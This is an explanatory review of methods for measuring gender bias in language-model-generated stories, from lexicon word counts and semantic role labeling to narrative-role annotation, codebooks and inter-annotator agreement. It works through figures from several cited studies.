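### Counting words from a lexicon

Muthukumarana and colleagues used lexicons to measure word choice in their bedtime stories. They planned 67,200 stories, five for each combination of 16 models, 35 countries, 12 storytellers and two listeners. The storytellers included parents, grandparents, aunts, uncles, a nanny, a teacher and a family doctor.

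The lexicons come from earlier research in psychology and computer science. Two cover agency and communion, eight cover high and low levels of sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness, and two short lists cover career and family. The software looked for whole words, phrases and the beginnings of words, so an entry like "achiev" matches both "achieve" and "achievement". A word can belong to several lexicons, so a rise in assertiveness words and a rise in agency words are not fully independent evidence. Some of the same words may contribute to both.

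To compare the two listeners, the researchers calculated a rate for each category and divided one rate by the other:

rate = 1,000 × matching words ÷ all words

rate ratio = rate in stories for sons ÷ rate in stories for daughters

The stories for daughters contained 187,660 agency words in about 5.84 million words of text, a rate of 32.14 per thousand. The stories for sons contained 203,607 in almost the same amount of text, a rate of 34.88. The rate ratio is 34.88 ÷ 32.14, or 1.085, so agency words were 8.5 percent more common in the stories for sons. The rates for communion words were 49.33 for daughters and 46.00 for sons, a ratio of 0.932, so these words were about 7 percent less common in the stories for sons.

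A rate ratio is easier to interpret than an odds ratio because it directly compares how often the words occur. For rare words the two are nearly the same. The odds ratio for agency would be 1.088.

### Combining agency and communion

The stories for daughters had 0.65 agency words for every communion word (32.14 ÷ 49.33), and the stories for sons had 0.76 (34.88 ÷ 46.00). Calculated from the unrounded ratios, the figure for sons was about 16 percent higher.

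These calculations pool all the stories, which could be misleading if more stories were missing for one listener than the other. Among the 15 models with enough usable stories, the agency rate for daughters ranged from 16.88 per thousand words for GPT-OSS 20B to 45.55 for Gemma 3 12B. If many of Gemma's stories for daughters had been missing, the overall rate for daughters would have been lower even if no model treated the listeners differently. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore also compared sons and daughters within each combination of model, country and storyteller. The adjusted difference in balance was 16.3 percent, so missing stories explain almost none of the difference.

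The researchers also had to allow for repetition within stories. If a story about a brave fox uses "brave" five times, those uses are not five independent pieces of evidence. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, the researchers randomly relabeled which stories in each combination were for sons, keeping each story's words together, and repeated this 2,000 times. The differences in agency and communion were too large to be explained by chance.

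Similar combined ratios can come from different patterns of word choice. The ratio of agency to communion language was higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, by about 8 percent for GPT-4.1 and 10 percent for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4.1 used almost the same amount of agency language for both listeners but about 6 percent less communion language for sons. Gemma used about 10 percent more agency language for sons and almost the same amount of communion language for both. A developer trying to correct the difference would need the separate rates to know which kind of language to adjust.

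### Sociability, ability and assertiveness

The narrower categories show larger differences. The table gives the rates per thousand words, with the percentage changes adjusted for model, country and storyteller. The four trait categories count words for high levels of each trait, so "sociability" means words for being sociable.

| Category | Daughters | Sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
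| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The largest difference is in the number of sociability words, but even that is only about one word in an average story of around 185 words.

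The increase in ability words is notable because Hentschel and colleagues' survey respondents rated women and men equal in instrumental competence. But the comparison is loose, because the survey was about adults and the lexicon word counts include words about anyone in a story.

Words for high morality were slightly more common in stories for sons, but words for low morality were 19 percent more common. The stories may have had more villains, or more wrongdoing for the hero to put right, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the sons' heroes behaved worse.

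### How consistent is the difference?

All 15 models with enough usable stories had a higher balance for sons in each of the five repetitions. The difference ranged from 2.5 percent for Mistral 7B to about 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Agency words were more common for sons, and communion words less common, whichever of the 35 countries the prompt named. The difference ranged from 0.4 percent (Philippines) to 16 percent (Iran) for agency words, and from 1.6 percent (India) to 13 percent (Japan) for communion words. Some individual models reversed the pattern for particular countries. These numbers measure how models respond to a country's name, not how people in that country tell stories. The 35 results are also not independent, because the same models wrote the stories for every country.

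The pattern also held for all 12 storytellers. To test whether the storyteller's gender mattered, Muthukumarana and colleagues compared four pairs, such as mother and father or aunt and uncle. Agency words were 7.5 percent more common for sons when the storyteller was a woman and 9.6 percent more common when the storyteller was a man. The difference between these two figures could easily be due to chance, as could the corresponding difference for communion words.

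Sociability words were about 11 percent less common in stories for sons than in stories for daughters when the storyteller was female, and 18 percent less common when the storyteller was male. The gap was 22 percent for fathers and 9 percent for grandmothers, although every storyteller asked for the same story.

### A 112 percent increase from 320 words

Career words were more than twice as common in the stories for sons as in those for daughters, by far the largest percentage difference in the table. But the software found only 320 career words in nearly 12 million words of text. The rates imply roughly 100 in the stories for daughters and 220 in those for sons. The stories for sons therefore had about one more career word in every 50,000 words, or about 270 stories.

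The increase is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 65 to 174 percent. Three models, including GPT-4.1, used no career words for either listener, so the result provides no evidence about them.

The lexicon is also a poor measure of work in a children's story. It contains only eight words, such as "executive" and "salary", and a story about a girl who becomes a doctor and opens a village clinic might not contain any of them. These office words appeared more often in stories for sons, but that doesn't show that sons heard about jobs twice as often. A better test would count occupations such as doctor, baker and pilot.

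### When a word does not mean what the lexicon assumes

Muthukumarana and colleagues dropped matches with a negation, so "brave" in "She was not brave" would not count as a sign of courage. They identified negations from the grammar of the sentence and from negative words up to three words away. They did not count a negated word toward the opposite category, so "She was not afraid" would add nothing to the count of assertiveness words. If one group's stories often expressed courage this way, the count would understate the courage in them.

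Some sentences reverse a word's meaning without negation. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of people writing stories with AI suggestions, gives the example "John felt uncomfortable taking the lead." It classed John as unassertive and a character who "was selected as the leader" as competitive, but a simple lexicon would count "lead" and "leader" as the same kind of evidence.

A correctly categorized word can also support a stereotype. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) points out that an existing verb dictionary classes "bake" as high in both agency and power. Female characters in the fairy tales often bake, which emphasizes their household role. A model's stories could therefore get a higher agency score for women if they showed women doing more housework such as baking.

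These errors matter most when they affect one group more than the other. If a lexicon misclassified 5 percent of the agency words in both sets of stories, the rate ratio would stay the same. Testing whether readers notice the same differences that the lexicons measure requires human annotators.

### Connecting words to a character

Counting words across a whole story doesn't show whom they describe. If a brave prince rescues a girl in a story for a daughter, "brave" is counted as a word from a daughter's story even though it describes the prince. Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, avoided this by collecting only the words grammatically linked to the main character.

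The researchers took ten sentences about each of 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary English-language novels and had GPT-3 continue every sentence five times. The sentences contained no gendered pronouns, so GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a woman in one continuation and a man in another. This gave the researchers 7,334 stories that they could pair by opening sentence. They could also compare GPT-3's stories with the text that followed each sentence in the novel.

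For each main character, software collected the adjectives that described the character and the verbs that had the character as their subject. From "Anna was brave and opened the door", it should collect "brave" and "opened". It would miss descriptions like the one in "Anna had long hair", collecting only "had", because "long" grammatically modifies "hair" and not "Anna".

Lucy and Bamman then scored these words for appearance, intellect and power, using word embeddings to measure how close each word's meaning was to the words in a lexicon. A word like "gorgeous" would score high for appearance even if the lexicon contained only "beautiful" and "pretty". They didn't count exact matches because a count misses such related words, and a few common words can dominate it.

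Power needed a different calculation, because opposites such as "strong" and "weak" appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. The researchers averaged the embeddings of 113 words for strength and dominance, and those of 141 words for weakness, fear and submission. The score of a word was:

power = similarity to (average strong word − average weak word)

The score is positive if the word is closer to the strong end and negative if it is closer to the weak end.

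GPT-3's descriptions of female characters scored higher for appearance and lower for power than its descriptions of male characters. Both differences remained in the paired stories, so the opening sentences can't explain them. Female characters also scored higher for intellect overall, but that difference was not significant in the paired stories. The novels showed similar gender differences, which suggests that GPT-3 was reproducing a pattern in human fiction.

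The researchers also tested whether changing the verb in the prompt would raise the scores. When the prompt made the character the subject of a powerful verb, characters who were not male still had lower average power scores than male characters in general. Verbs about thinking did raise the intellect scores.

Lucy and Bamman also looked for differences without a lexicon by using topic modeling, which groups words that tend to appear together. A topic about family took up 1.4 percentage points more of the stories about women than of those about men. In the paired stories the gap was only 0.7 points, so some of the original gap may have come from the opening sentences. The gap for a topic about appearance fell only slightly, from 0.7 to 0.6 points.

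GPT-3 is now several generations old, and the study's scores can't be converted into a number of words per story. The design is still useful for later work because it combines paired prompts, words tied to one character and a comparison with human writing.

### Appearance in bedtime stories

A newer way to connect descriptions to a character is to have a language model list them. Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) collected 5,531 bedtime stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral for *Biased Tales*. A typical prompt was "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." Other prompts added the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion.

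Two people listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o did the same for the rest. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4o included one to list the character's physical features and another to list attributes in general, using only what the text contained. An attribute can be a phrase, so this method can record "curly blond hair", which a search for adjectives attached to the character would miss. The researchers sorted the 2,536 different attributes into five groups: physical, emotional, mental, moral and other.

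The paper reports that attributes related to appearance were 55.26 percent more common for girls than for boys. It does not give the underlying counts or say whether the figure compares numbers or shares of attributes. Physical attributes made up 12.7 percent of all attributes on average, ranging from 6.5 percent for Mixtral to 19.1 percent for Llama 3. If they made up 10 percent of the attributes for boys, a 55 percent increase would bring them to 15.5 percent for girls.

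The individual attributes show the same pattern. "Hair" was most strongly associated with daughters, followed by "black" and "gentle", while "adventurous", "hero" and "brave" were associated with sons. All the correlations were weak, at 0.14 or less. GPT-4o may also have been more likely to label mentions of appearance when the character was a girl, which would exaggerate the difference. Repeating the comparison with only the 1,000 stories that people labeled would test this.

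Rooein and colleagues also tried a method that needs no lexicon or list of attributes. They trained a small neural network to predict from a story's words whether the request had mentioned a daughter, a son or a child. It was right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.4 percent for always choosing the most common answer. The stories clearly differed, but not necessarily in a stereotyped way. The researchers removed words such as "girl" and "boy", but the network could still use a name like "Lily", which was typical of GPT-4o's stories for daughters.

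### The listener and the main character

Rooein and colleagues describe their result on appearance as a comparison of girl and boy protagonists, but their prompts specified only the listener, so a story for a daughter could be about a boy, a grandmother or an animal. In the stories for a "child", "fur" and "white coat" were among the most typical attributes, which suggests that many of the heroes were animals. Part of the difference in appearance words could therefore come from the choice of hero.

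The same applies to the word counts by Muthukumarana and colleagues. Suppose a model uses 30 agency words per thousand in any story about a girl and 36 in any story about a boy, whoever is listening. If 80 percent of the stories for daughters are about girls and 80 percent of those for sons are about boys, the average rates are 31.2 for daughters and 34.8 for sons, a rate ratio of 1.12. The listener still affects only whether the story is about a girl or a boy.

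In this example, if a developer made the model choose heroes the same way for both listeners, the difference between stories for daughters and stories for sons would disappear. The girls in the stories would still have less agency than the boys. To detect that, researchers would have to record each hero's gender and compare the words describing girls and boys within the stories for each listener.

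## Measuring the roles characters are given

The words linked to a character show how a model describes her, but not how much she matters to the plot. Two characters can both be brave and busy while only one of them solves the problem. Researchers therefore also study characters' roles. A semantic role is a character's part in the action of a sentence, either as the one who acts (the agent) or the one acted on (the patient). A narrative role is a character's function in the whole story, such as leader, supporter, villain or rescued person.

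### Who did what to whom

Making sense of an event largely comes down to one question, "Who did what to whom", as Jurafsky and Martin (2015) explain in their textbook chapter *Semantic Role Labeling*. Software for semantic role labeling answers it one verb at a time. It marks the agent, who typically acts on purpose or causes a change, and the patient, which typically undergoes one. For the garage story, in which Anna holds a lamp while Tom fixes an engine, the result would look roughly like this:

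| Verb | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | Tom | the engine |
| held | Anna | the lamp |
| said | Tom | "Almost there" |
| smiled | Anna | – |
| roared | the engine | – |

Anna is assisting Tom, since she holds the lamp so that he can work. The software labels each verb separately, so it doesn't record that her action serves his. Tom and Anna are each the agent of two verbs, and neither is a patient, so a count of agents makes their roles look equal.

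Semantic roles have an advantage over grammatical subjects, which Lucy and Bamman used to collect their characters' verbs, because they identify who performs an action even when the sentence is passive. In "The engine was fixed by Tom", Tom is the agent even though the engine is the subject.

### Verbs that imply power

Some verbs make their agent seem weak or passive, as when a princess waits for a prince. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) provides lexicons of what verbs imply about the people involved, with three raters judging each verb. They rated 1,700 verbs for power, meaning which of the two parties the verb puts in the stronger position. For example, "dominate" puts its agent above the other person, while "implore" puts its agent below. They rated 2,000 verbs for agency, meaning whether the agent seems decisive and able to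 move their own storyline forward. The raters saw only placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so a character's gender couldn't influence them.

Sap and colleagues then applied the lexicons to 772 film scripts. Male characters were more often the agents of high-agency and high-power verbs, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of text about each character. For each standard deviation increase in a character's high-agency score, the odds that the character was a woman were 61 percent lower. The method also showed differences between heroines, with Elsa in *Frozen* having considerably more power and agency in plot summaries than her sister or Disney's Cinderella.

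The lexicons add only limited information to an agent count. About 73 percent of the verbs give the agent more power and 78 percent imply high agency, so almost any character who does something scores well. Anna might get the same agency score for "held" as Tom gets for "fixed". The ratings are also rough, since two raters chose the same label only 56 percent of the time for power and 51 percent for agency, although they rarely chose opposite labels.

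A verb with a fixed rating also gets the same score whatever the rest of the sentence says, though holding a lamp for somebody implies far less power than holding somebody prisoner. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) describes a passage that gave gay people a high agency score because the word "homosexual" appeared in the subject of "violate", even though the word described relationships rather than people who were doing anything. Some later work takes context into account. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) adjusts a verb's scores to the surrounding text, and *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) uses ratings of verbs in full sentences, such as one about a firefighter who rescues a boy.

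### Men and women as agents

Su and colleagues applied semantic role labeling to the thirty-word stories that GPT-4 wrote about 62 urban places. Their "agency rate" reflects how often the software identified the man or the woman as an agent.

| Stories | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character, private place | 81.4% | 51.4% | 30.0 |
| One character, public place | 80.0% | 50.4% | 29.6 |
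| Man and woman, private place | 95.3% | 78.3% | 17.0 |
| Man and woman, public place | 92.8% | 67.8% | 25.0 |

In the shared scenes, the two rates add up to well over 100 percent, so both characters could be agents in the same story, as Tom and Anna are.

Su and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 systematically gives men more agency than women, wherever the story takes place. The rates support this. But the gap was widest when the characters were alone, and women were agents much more often in company than alone, so the rates don't suggest that the presence of men reduces women's agency.

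Part of the gap may come from how GPT-4 constructs sentences about women. Su and colleagues published three examples of stories about a woman alone. In each, something belonging to the woman acts in her place: her silhouette "pirouetted", her shoulders "relaxed" and her exhaustion "morphed" into a smile. In the three matching stories about men, the main subject is "he", "John" or "the man". If the software didn't count a woman's shoulders as the woman, she would lose an agent role in every such sentence. The gap could then still reflect a real difference in portrayal, but it wouldn't show that men do more in the stories.

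### Leaders, supporters, observers and dependents

For the 1,860 scenes with both a man and a woman, Su and colleagues also measured narrative roles. They had GPT-4o give each character one of four labels, which they converted into points:

- A *leader* (3 points) starts or directs the main action.
- A *supporter* (2 points) takes part but follows or assists the other person.
- An *observer* (1 point) is present but doesn't join the main activity.
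- A *dependent* (0 points) relies on the other person for help, guidance or protection.

By these definitions, Tom leads and Anna supports, which is exactly what the agent count missed.

| Place | Character | Leader | Supporter | Observer | Dependent | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Man | 44.0% | 17.4% | 37.7% | 0.9% | 2.05 |
| Private | Woman | 35.1% | 37.0% | 27.5% | 0.4% | 2.07 |
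| Public | Man | 31.3% | 12.3% | 50.4% | 6.0% | 1.69 |
| Public | Woman | 36.0% | 25.7% | 32.0% | 6.3% | 1.91 |

Su and colleagues emphasize their finding that men lead more often in private places and women in public ones. The evidence that women lead more often in public is thin, since women received 465 leader labels there and men received 404. A fair coin tossed 869 times would give a split at least that uneven about once in 25 attempts. The thirty scenes for each place probably also resemble one another, which weakens the evidence further.

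The other labels show a clearer pattern. In both kinds of place, women were supporters about twice as often as men, and men were observers more often than women.

Men in public scenes were agents far more often than women, even though half of the men were only observers. This can happen because an observer can still be the agent of a verb. In "He watched her dance", the man is the agent of "watched", although the woman's dancing is the main activity.

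### Do the four roles form an even scale?

Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 assume that the step from supporter to leader is as large as the step from observer to supporter. In private places, the result depends on that assumption. Compared with women, men there had 51 more leader labels, 112 fewer supporter labels and 58 more observer labels. If a supporter is worth *s* points, men's total minus women's total is:

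3 × 51 − 112*s* + 1 × 58 = 211 − 112*s*

The difference is −13 when *s* is 2, so women score slightly higher, but it is about +9 when *s* is 1.8, so men score higher. The nearly equal averages of 2.05 and 2.07 therefore don't mean that GPT-4 treated the two characters alike. The result for public places is more robust, because women still score higher even if a supporter gets only 1 point, the same as an observer.

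The order of the roles is debatable too. If a woman dances in a park while a man watches from a bench, she is arguably the leader and he is the observer, but attracting attention isn't the same as being in charge. The only worked example in GPT-4o's instructions is also questionable. In it, a man offers a woman his seat on a bus and she declines. The example labels him the leader and her the supporter, although she neither follows nor assists him. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with those of two linguists on a sample, but that doesn't show that the categories measure power. Reporting the share of each role, as in the table, at least avoids having to give each role a score.

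### Rescuers and villains in longer stories

A thirty-word story has little room for a plot in which one character rescues another from danger. Raffini and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for stories of about 500 words and read five from each closely. They adapted five roles from the folklorist Vladimir Propp, who identified recurring character types in folktales. Each story had to include a main character, a villain, a helper, a desired character and a dispatcher, who sends the main character on the quest. The researchers replaced Propp's "hero" and "princess" with the more neutral "main character" and "desired character".

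Women were the main characters in 73 percent of the stories. Men made up 67 percent of the helpers, 62 percent of the dispatchers and all of the villains. Women and men filled the role of desired character equally often, and in one story an object filled it.

The models' plots often preserve the old pattern of hero and princess, although the main characters alone suggest that the models have abandoned it. In one of Gemini's stories, the heroine flees from the villain and the man in the "desired" role saves her. In another, a female ship's captain tries to rescue a man but fails, and all the characters die. Claude's heroines protect places such as a lighthouse or a library with the help of a group, which may include a female professor or police inspector. But when the conflict turns physical, a man typically steps in to protect the heroine.

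Four of ChatGPT's five stories have a male hero, and two of those heroes rescue a woman. One of the women questions the rescue convention, telling her rescuer, "You didn't save me. You only broke the cage."

Male and female characters also behaved differently in the same role. The desired women were mostly inactive, serving as companions, captives or sources of inspiration, while the desired men more often guided or protected someone. Raffini and colleagues therefore argue that changing the main character's gender is not enough to remove narrative bias.

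### What fifteen stories can show

Gemini and Claude made the main character a woman every time, while ChatGPT did so in one story out of five, so the overall figure of 73 percent doesn't describe any of the three models. Even if all 15 stories were a random sample from a single model, 11 female leads would be compatible with a true share between about 48 and 89 percent.

The evidence on villains is much stronger. If male and female villains were equally likely, all fifteen would be men only about once in 33,000 attempts. The stories are not entirely independent, since Gemini named its main character Elara in all five of its stories, but chance is still a poor explanation.

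The rescues are harder to interpret because there is little to compare them with. The prompt required a helper, and the male heroes had male helpers too. To show that female leads are rescued more often than male leads, researchers would need to know how often somebody saves a male lead. The stories have only four male leads, all from ChatGPT, which is too few to estimate this. The prompt may also have encouraged rescue plots by asking for a villain and a desired character, roles taken from tales in which a hero wins a princess.

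Fifteen stories are enough to show that a portrayal exists and how it works. A single heroine who seems strong but still depends on a man for the decisive action shows that counting female leads can miss this kind of dependence. Researchers can then look for this pattern in a larger sample.

### Who solves the problem?

Researchers looking for rescues in hundreds of stories need questions that an annotator can answer consistently. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain et al., 2026) is a useful model, although it studies age rather than gender. Its 594 stories came from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. For each story, Claude Opus 5.5 recorded who resolved the main character's central problem and whether anyone gave the character substantial help.

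Older main characters solved their own problem in 46 percent of their stories and younger ones in 57 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But younger people helped the older characters in about 55 percent of their stories, while people their own age did in only 8 percent. Solving a problem and receiving help are therefore worth recording separately.

Help can also turn into control. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." A sentiment score or a count of helpers would not show that she made the decision for him. A gender study could use the same questions and add one about who makes the important decisions. In the garage story, Tom solves the problem and Anna helps.

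Researchers can also build the roles into the prompt and see whom the model puts in them. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from 2023 this way. Half of its 100 prompts described a dominant and a subordinate character, such as a doctor caring for a patient, without specifying anyone's race, gender or sexual orientation. Nobody has to label the roles afterwards, because the prompt defines them, but this design can't show how often a model would create such a hierarchy by itself.

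### Motives and traits that the text doesn't state

A character's role also depends on their motives, which short stories often leave unstated. In 2021, Huang, Brahman and colleagues tried to infer such information automatically in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write very short stories from titles, and treated the most-mentioned character in each story as the protagonist. They then replaced names and pronouns with placeholders and passed the sentences to COMeT, a model that makes commonsense inferences about everyday events.

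One of their examples begins with Tina making spaghetti for her boyfriend. COMeT inferred from this sentence that Tina was friendly, wanted to feed somebody and would make the other person grateful. None of this is in the text, so a lexicon applied to the sentence would find nothing.

Male protagonists' inferred traits were closer to words about intellect, and female protagonists' to words about appearance. The women's inferred motives more often concerned family, the body or sex, while the men's more often concerned leisure, money, power or risk. Overall mental states barely differed, but female protagonists were more likely to make others feel positive. *Insidious by Design* (2026) reports a similar contrast in stories by newer models.

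Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the protagonist's gender from COMeT's inferences alone. It was right 68 percent of the time, which they take as evidence of significant bias. But men were the protagonists in 3,619 of the 5,697 stories with an identified gender. If the test stories had the same mix, always predicting "male" would have been right about 64 percent of the time, so the inferences were less informative about gender than the 68 percent figure suggests. COMeT may also have added stereotypes, although the placeholders reduce that risk.

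COMeT could handle only simple events, one sentence at a time. *Show, Don't Tell* (Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with larger language models on 2,000 generated stories that show characters' intellect, appearance and power only through their actions. A language model that read the whole story and labeled each trait as low, neutral or high was the most accurate. Reading one sentence at a time was less accurate, and COMeT was the least accurate. This fits the garage story, where Anna's dependence on Tom becomes clear only when the reader connects her worry, his repair and her relief.

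The most accurate method was also among the least fair. When Jaipersaud and colleagues edited the stories to make a character a woman, the accuracy of the power labels fell by about 6 percent, but making the character a man caused no such drop. Across all the groups they tested, the most common new error was labeling a low portrayal as neutral. In a study of generated stories, such errors could lead researchers to miss female characters who are portrayed as weak.

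### Emotional plots and heroic ones

A model can also associate a whole type of plot with one gender. *Unveiling gender bias in LLM-generated hero and heroine narratives* tests this using two established story patterns. The Hero's Journey, which Joseph Campbell described in 1949, follows a hero through trials and back home. The Heroine's Journey is a counterpart centered on women. Six models wrote stories following these patterns. The researchers changed each protagonist's gender, kept everything else the same, and asked the same models to identify which pattern each story followed.

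The models often mistook emotional stories about men for Heroine's Journeys, and stories about women in conflicts that depended on logic for Hero's Journeys. In these cases, the models seem to have relied on the story's content, treating emotion as a sign of the heroine's plot and logic as a sign of the hero's. This reflects a gender stereotype about which kinds of story belong to women. The researchers conclude that the models often relied on the protagonist's gender to classify the plot, but a model that did so would label a woman's story a Heroine's Journey whatever happened in it.

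### The same failure, explained differently

Two characters can have the same role and outcome but come across very differently, depending on the reason given in the story. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from comics and storyboards that image models generated about a truck driver and an optometrist. When the characters failed to help with an event, the pictures showed the truck driver as confused or incompetent but the optometrist as too busy.

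The contrast here is between occupations, but a similar one could appear between genders. Suppose Tom can't start the engine because a part is missing, while in the matching story Anna can't start it because she doesn't understand engines. Both are agents who lead the repair and fail, so every measure of role described so far would give the same result for both. To catch the difference, annotators would have to record whether each failure was caused by the character or by the circumstances.

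## Annotating stories reliably

If a story says that Anna can't start the engine, one reader may blame her and another may blame a faulty part. Labels for roles, motives and causes depend on judgments like this, so researchers have to show that different people would label the same story similarly. They choose a unit to label, then write and pilot a codebook. Several people label stories independently, and the researchers measure their agreement and resolve their disagreements. If a language model will label the remaining stories, the researchers also test its labels against the human ones.

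### Choosing the unit

The unit is what gets labeled, which can be a word, a character, a story or a pair of stories. In the garage story, an annotator could label "worried" as a negative emotion, Anna as a supporter, or the whole story as one where a man solves the problem. For roles, the character is usually the best unit, because a single label on a story can't describe two people. However, the two characters' labels are not independent, because if Tom is the leader, Anna is less likely to be one.

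Annotators also need to know whether a question concerns the events or the way the story presents them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) calls the chronological events the "fabula" and their presentation the "discourse". Tom is the answer to "Who fixes the engine?", which is about the fabula, and Anna is the answer to "Whose feelings does the story describe?", which is about the discourse. If asked only "Who is the main character?", one annotator may choose Tom and another Anna without either making a mistake.

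### Writing the codebook

A codebook contains the definitions, rules and examples that annotators follow. For their four roles, Su and colleagues wrote a one-sentence definition of each and gave one worked example. That leaves some cases open, such as a supporter who later takes over. A fuller entry for that role might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Supporter |
|---|---|
| Definition | The character takes part in the main activity but follows or assists someone else. |
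| Example | Tom fixes the engine while Anna holds the lamp so that he can see. Anna is a supporter. |
| Near misses | Anna only watches from the doorway (observer). Anna tells Tom which part to replace (leader). Anna is stuck under the car and Tom frees her (dependent). |
| If the role changes | Label the character's part in solving the main problem. If Anna holds the lamp but then fixes the engine herself, she is a leader. |
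| Ignore | Gender, feelings and manners. Anna's worry does not make her a dependent. |

The near misses are the most useful part, because annotators rarely disagree about clear cases. The last row is meant to keep the annotators' own stereotypes out of the labels. To check whether it works, researchers can include some stories twice, far apart, with Tom and Anna swapped in the second copy. If an annotator labels the lamp-holder a supporter when the character is Anna but an observer when the character is Tom, gender is affecting the labels.

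Badly chosen examples can also distort the labels. Kumar and colleagues showed three annotators 100 pairs of texts, 50 in English and 50 in Hindi. Both texts in a pair were about a worker of the same occupation and gender, but only one came from a prompt that specified a personality. The annotators had to choose the text with more gender stereotyping. In all three worked examples in their instructions, the answer given as correct was the text whose narrator was withdrawn, detached or full of self-doubt, while the other text described someone doing a job well. Detachment was counted as a stereotype in a male bus conductor, and withdrawal was counted as one in a female data entry operator.

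An annotator could learn from these examples to choose the more emotional text as the more stereotyped one, regardless of the worker's gender. Prompts that specify a personality probably produce emotional texts more often, so the examples may have led annotators to agree more and to choose the texts from those prompts more often. A fourth example in which the emotional text was the less stereotyped one would have helped to prevent this.

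### Ratings and pairwise choices

Annotators can rate each text separately or compare two. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated three-sentence passages separately, scoring each from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as how central a character's emotions are or how strongly the passage evokes a particular place. The passages came from web pages, books and other texts used to train language models, not from generated stories.

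Once annotators have rated 1,000 stories on a scale, researchers can compare any group of stories with any other. But people use scales differently. One reader might give Anna a 2 for decisiveness and Tom a 3, while another gives them a 3 and a 4. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, two people's ratings of the same passage differed by a little over half a point on average.

A pairwise choice avoids this problem, since both of those readers would choose Tom as the more decisive. It also makes small differences easier to notice. But it doesn't show whether both texts are heavily stereotyped or neither is.

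Studies differ in whether they allow a tie. Muthukumarana and colleagues had annotators rate which of two bedtime stories showed more of a quality, from −2 (much more in story A) to +2 (much more in story B). A 0 meant that the stories were about equal or both lacked the quality, and a separate code marked pairs that an annotator couldn't judge. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) compared messages that models wrote to persuade a woman or a man, for example to swap shifts with a coworker. Annotators could answer "the same" only if they didn't see even a slight difference. Kumar and colleagues left out "neither" so that every pair would get a definite judgment.

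Annotators who can't answer "neither" must pick a text even when both are equally stereotyped, and these forced choices can inflate a result. In 66 percent of the English pairs, most of Kumar and colleagues' annotators chose the text with a specified personality as more stereotyped. Suppose that text was really more stereotyped in only 32 percent of the pairs, and the annotators chose at random in the other 68 percent. Random choice would favor it in half of those, or 34 percent of all pairs, so the total would still be 66 percent.

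In this case, the annotators were clearly not guessing at random. Three people guessing between two answers would all agree a quarter of the time, so guessing on that scale would have produced unanimous answers for only 49 percent of the pairs, but the annotators were unanimous on 76 percent. They were responding to something they all noticed, though it may have been emotion rather than stereotyping.

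### Piloting and labeling independently

In a pilot, two or more people try out the codebook on perhaps twenty or thirty stories and compare their answers. Suppose Anna hands Tom a wrench before he asks for it. If one annotator calls this assisting and another calls it taking the initiative, the codebook needs another rule. The pilot stories should not count toward the final agreement figure, because the annotators have already discussed them.

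In the main round, annotators work alone and, where possible, without knowing what the researchers expect to find. For the persuasive messages, Pauli and colleagues recruited seven volunteers who did not know the hypothesis. The team randomized the order of the texts in each pair and limited each batch to 35 to 40 pairs so that the annotators wouldn't tire.

Annotators can sometimes guess the hypothesis from the text. Pauli and colleagues also studied political arguments aimed at women or men, and found a word that identified gender in 98 percent of the arguments for women and 73 percent of those for men. For the messages, the figures were only 11 and 13 percent. Somebody who reads "As a woman, you understand" knows who the audience is and may expect a warmer appeal. Most stories reveal their characters' gender through pronouns, so researchers can give some annotators copies with neutral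 names and pronouns, then check whether the labels change.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who guess will still agree some of the time. Chance-corrected coefficients therefore measure how far agreement exceeds this level:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 100 characters is a supporter:

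| | Second annotator: supporter | Second annotator: other role |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: supporter | 15 | 15 |
| First annotator: other role | 5 | 65 |

Two annotators agree on 80 of 100 characters. *Cohen's kappa* estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. The first uses "supporter" for 30 percent of the characters and the second for 20 percent, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ 0.38, or 0.474.

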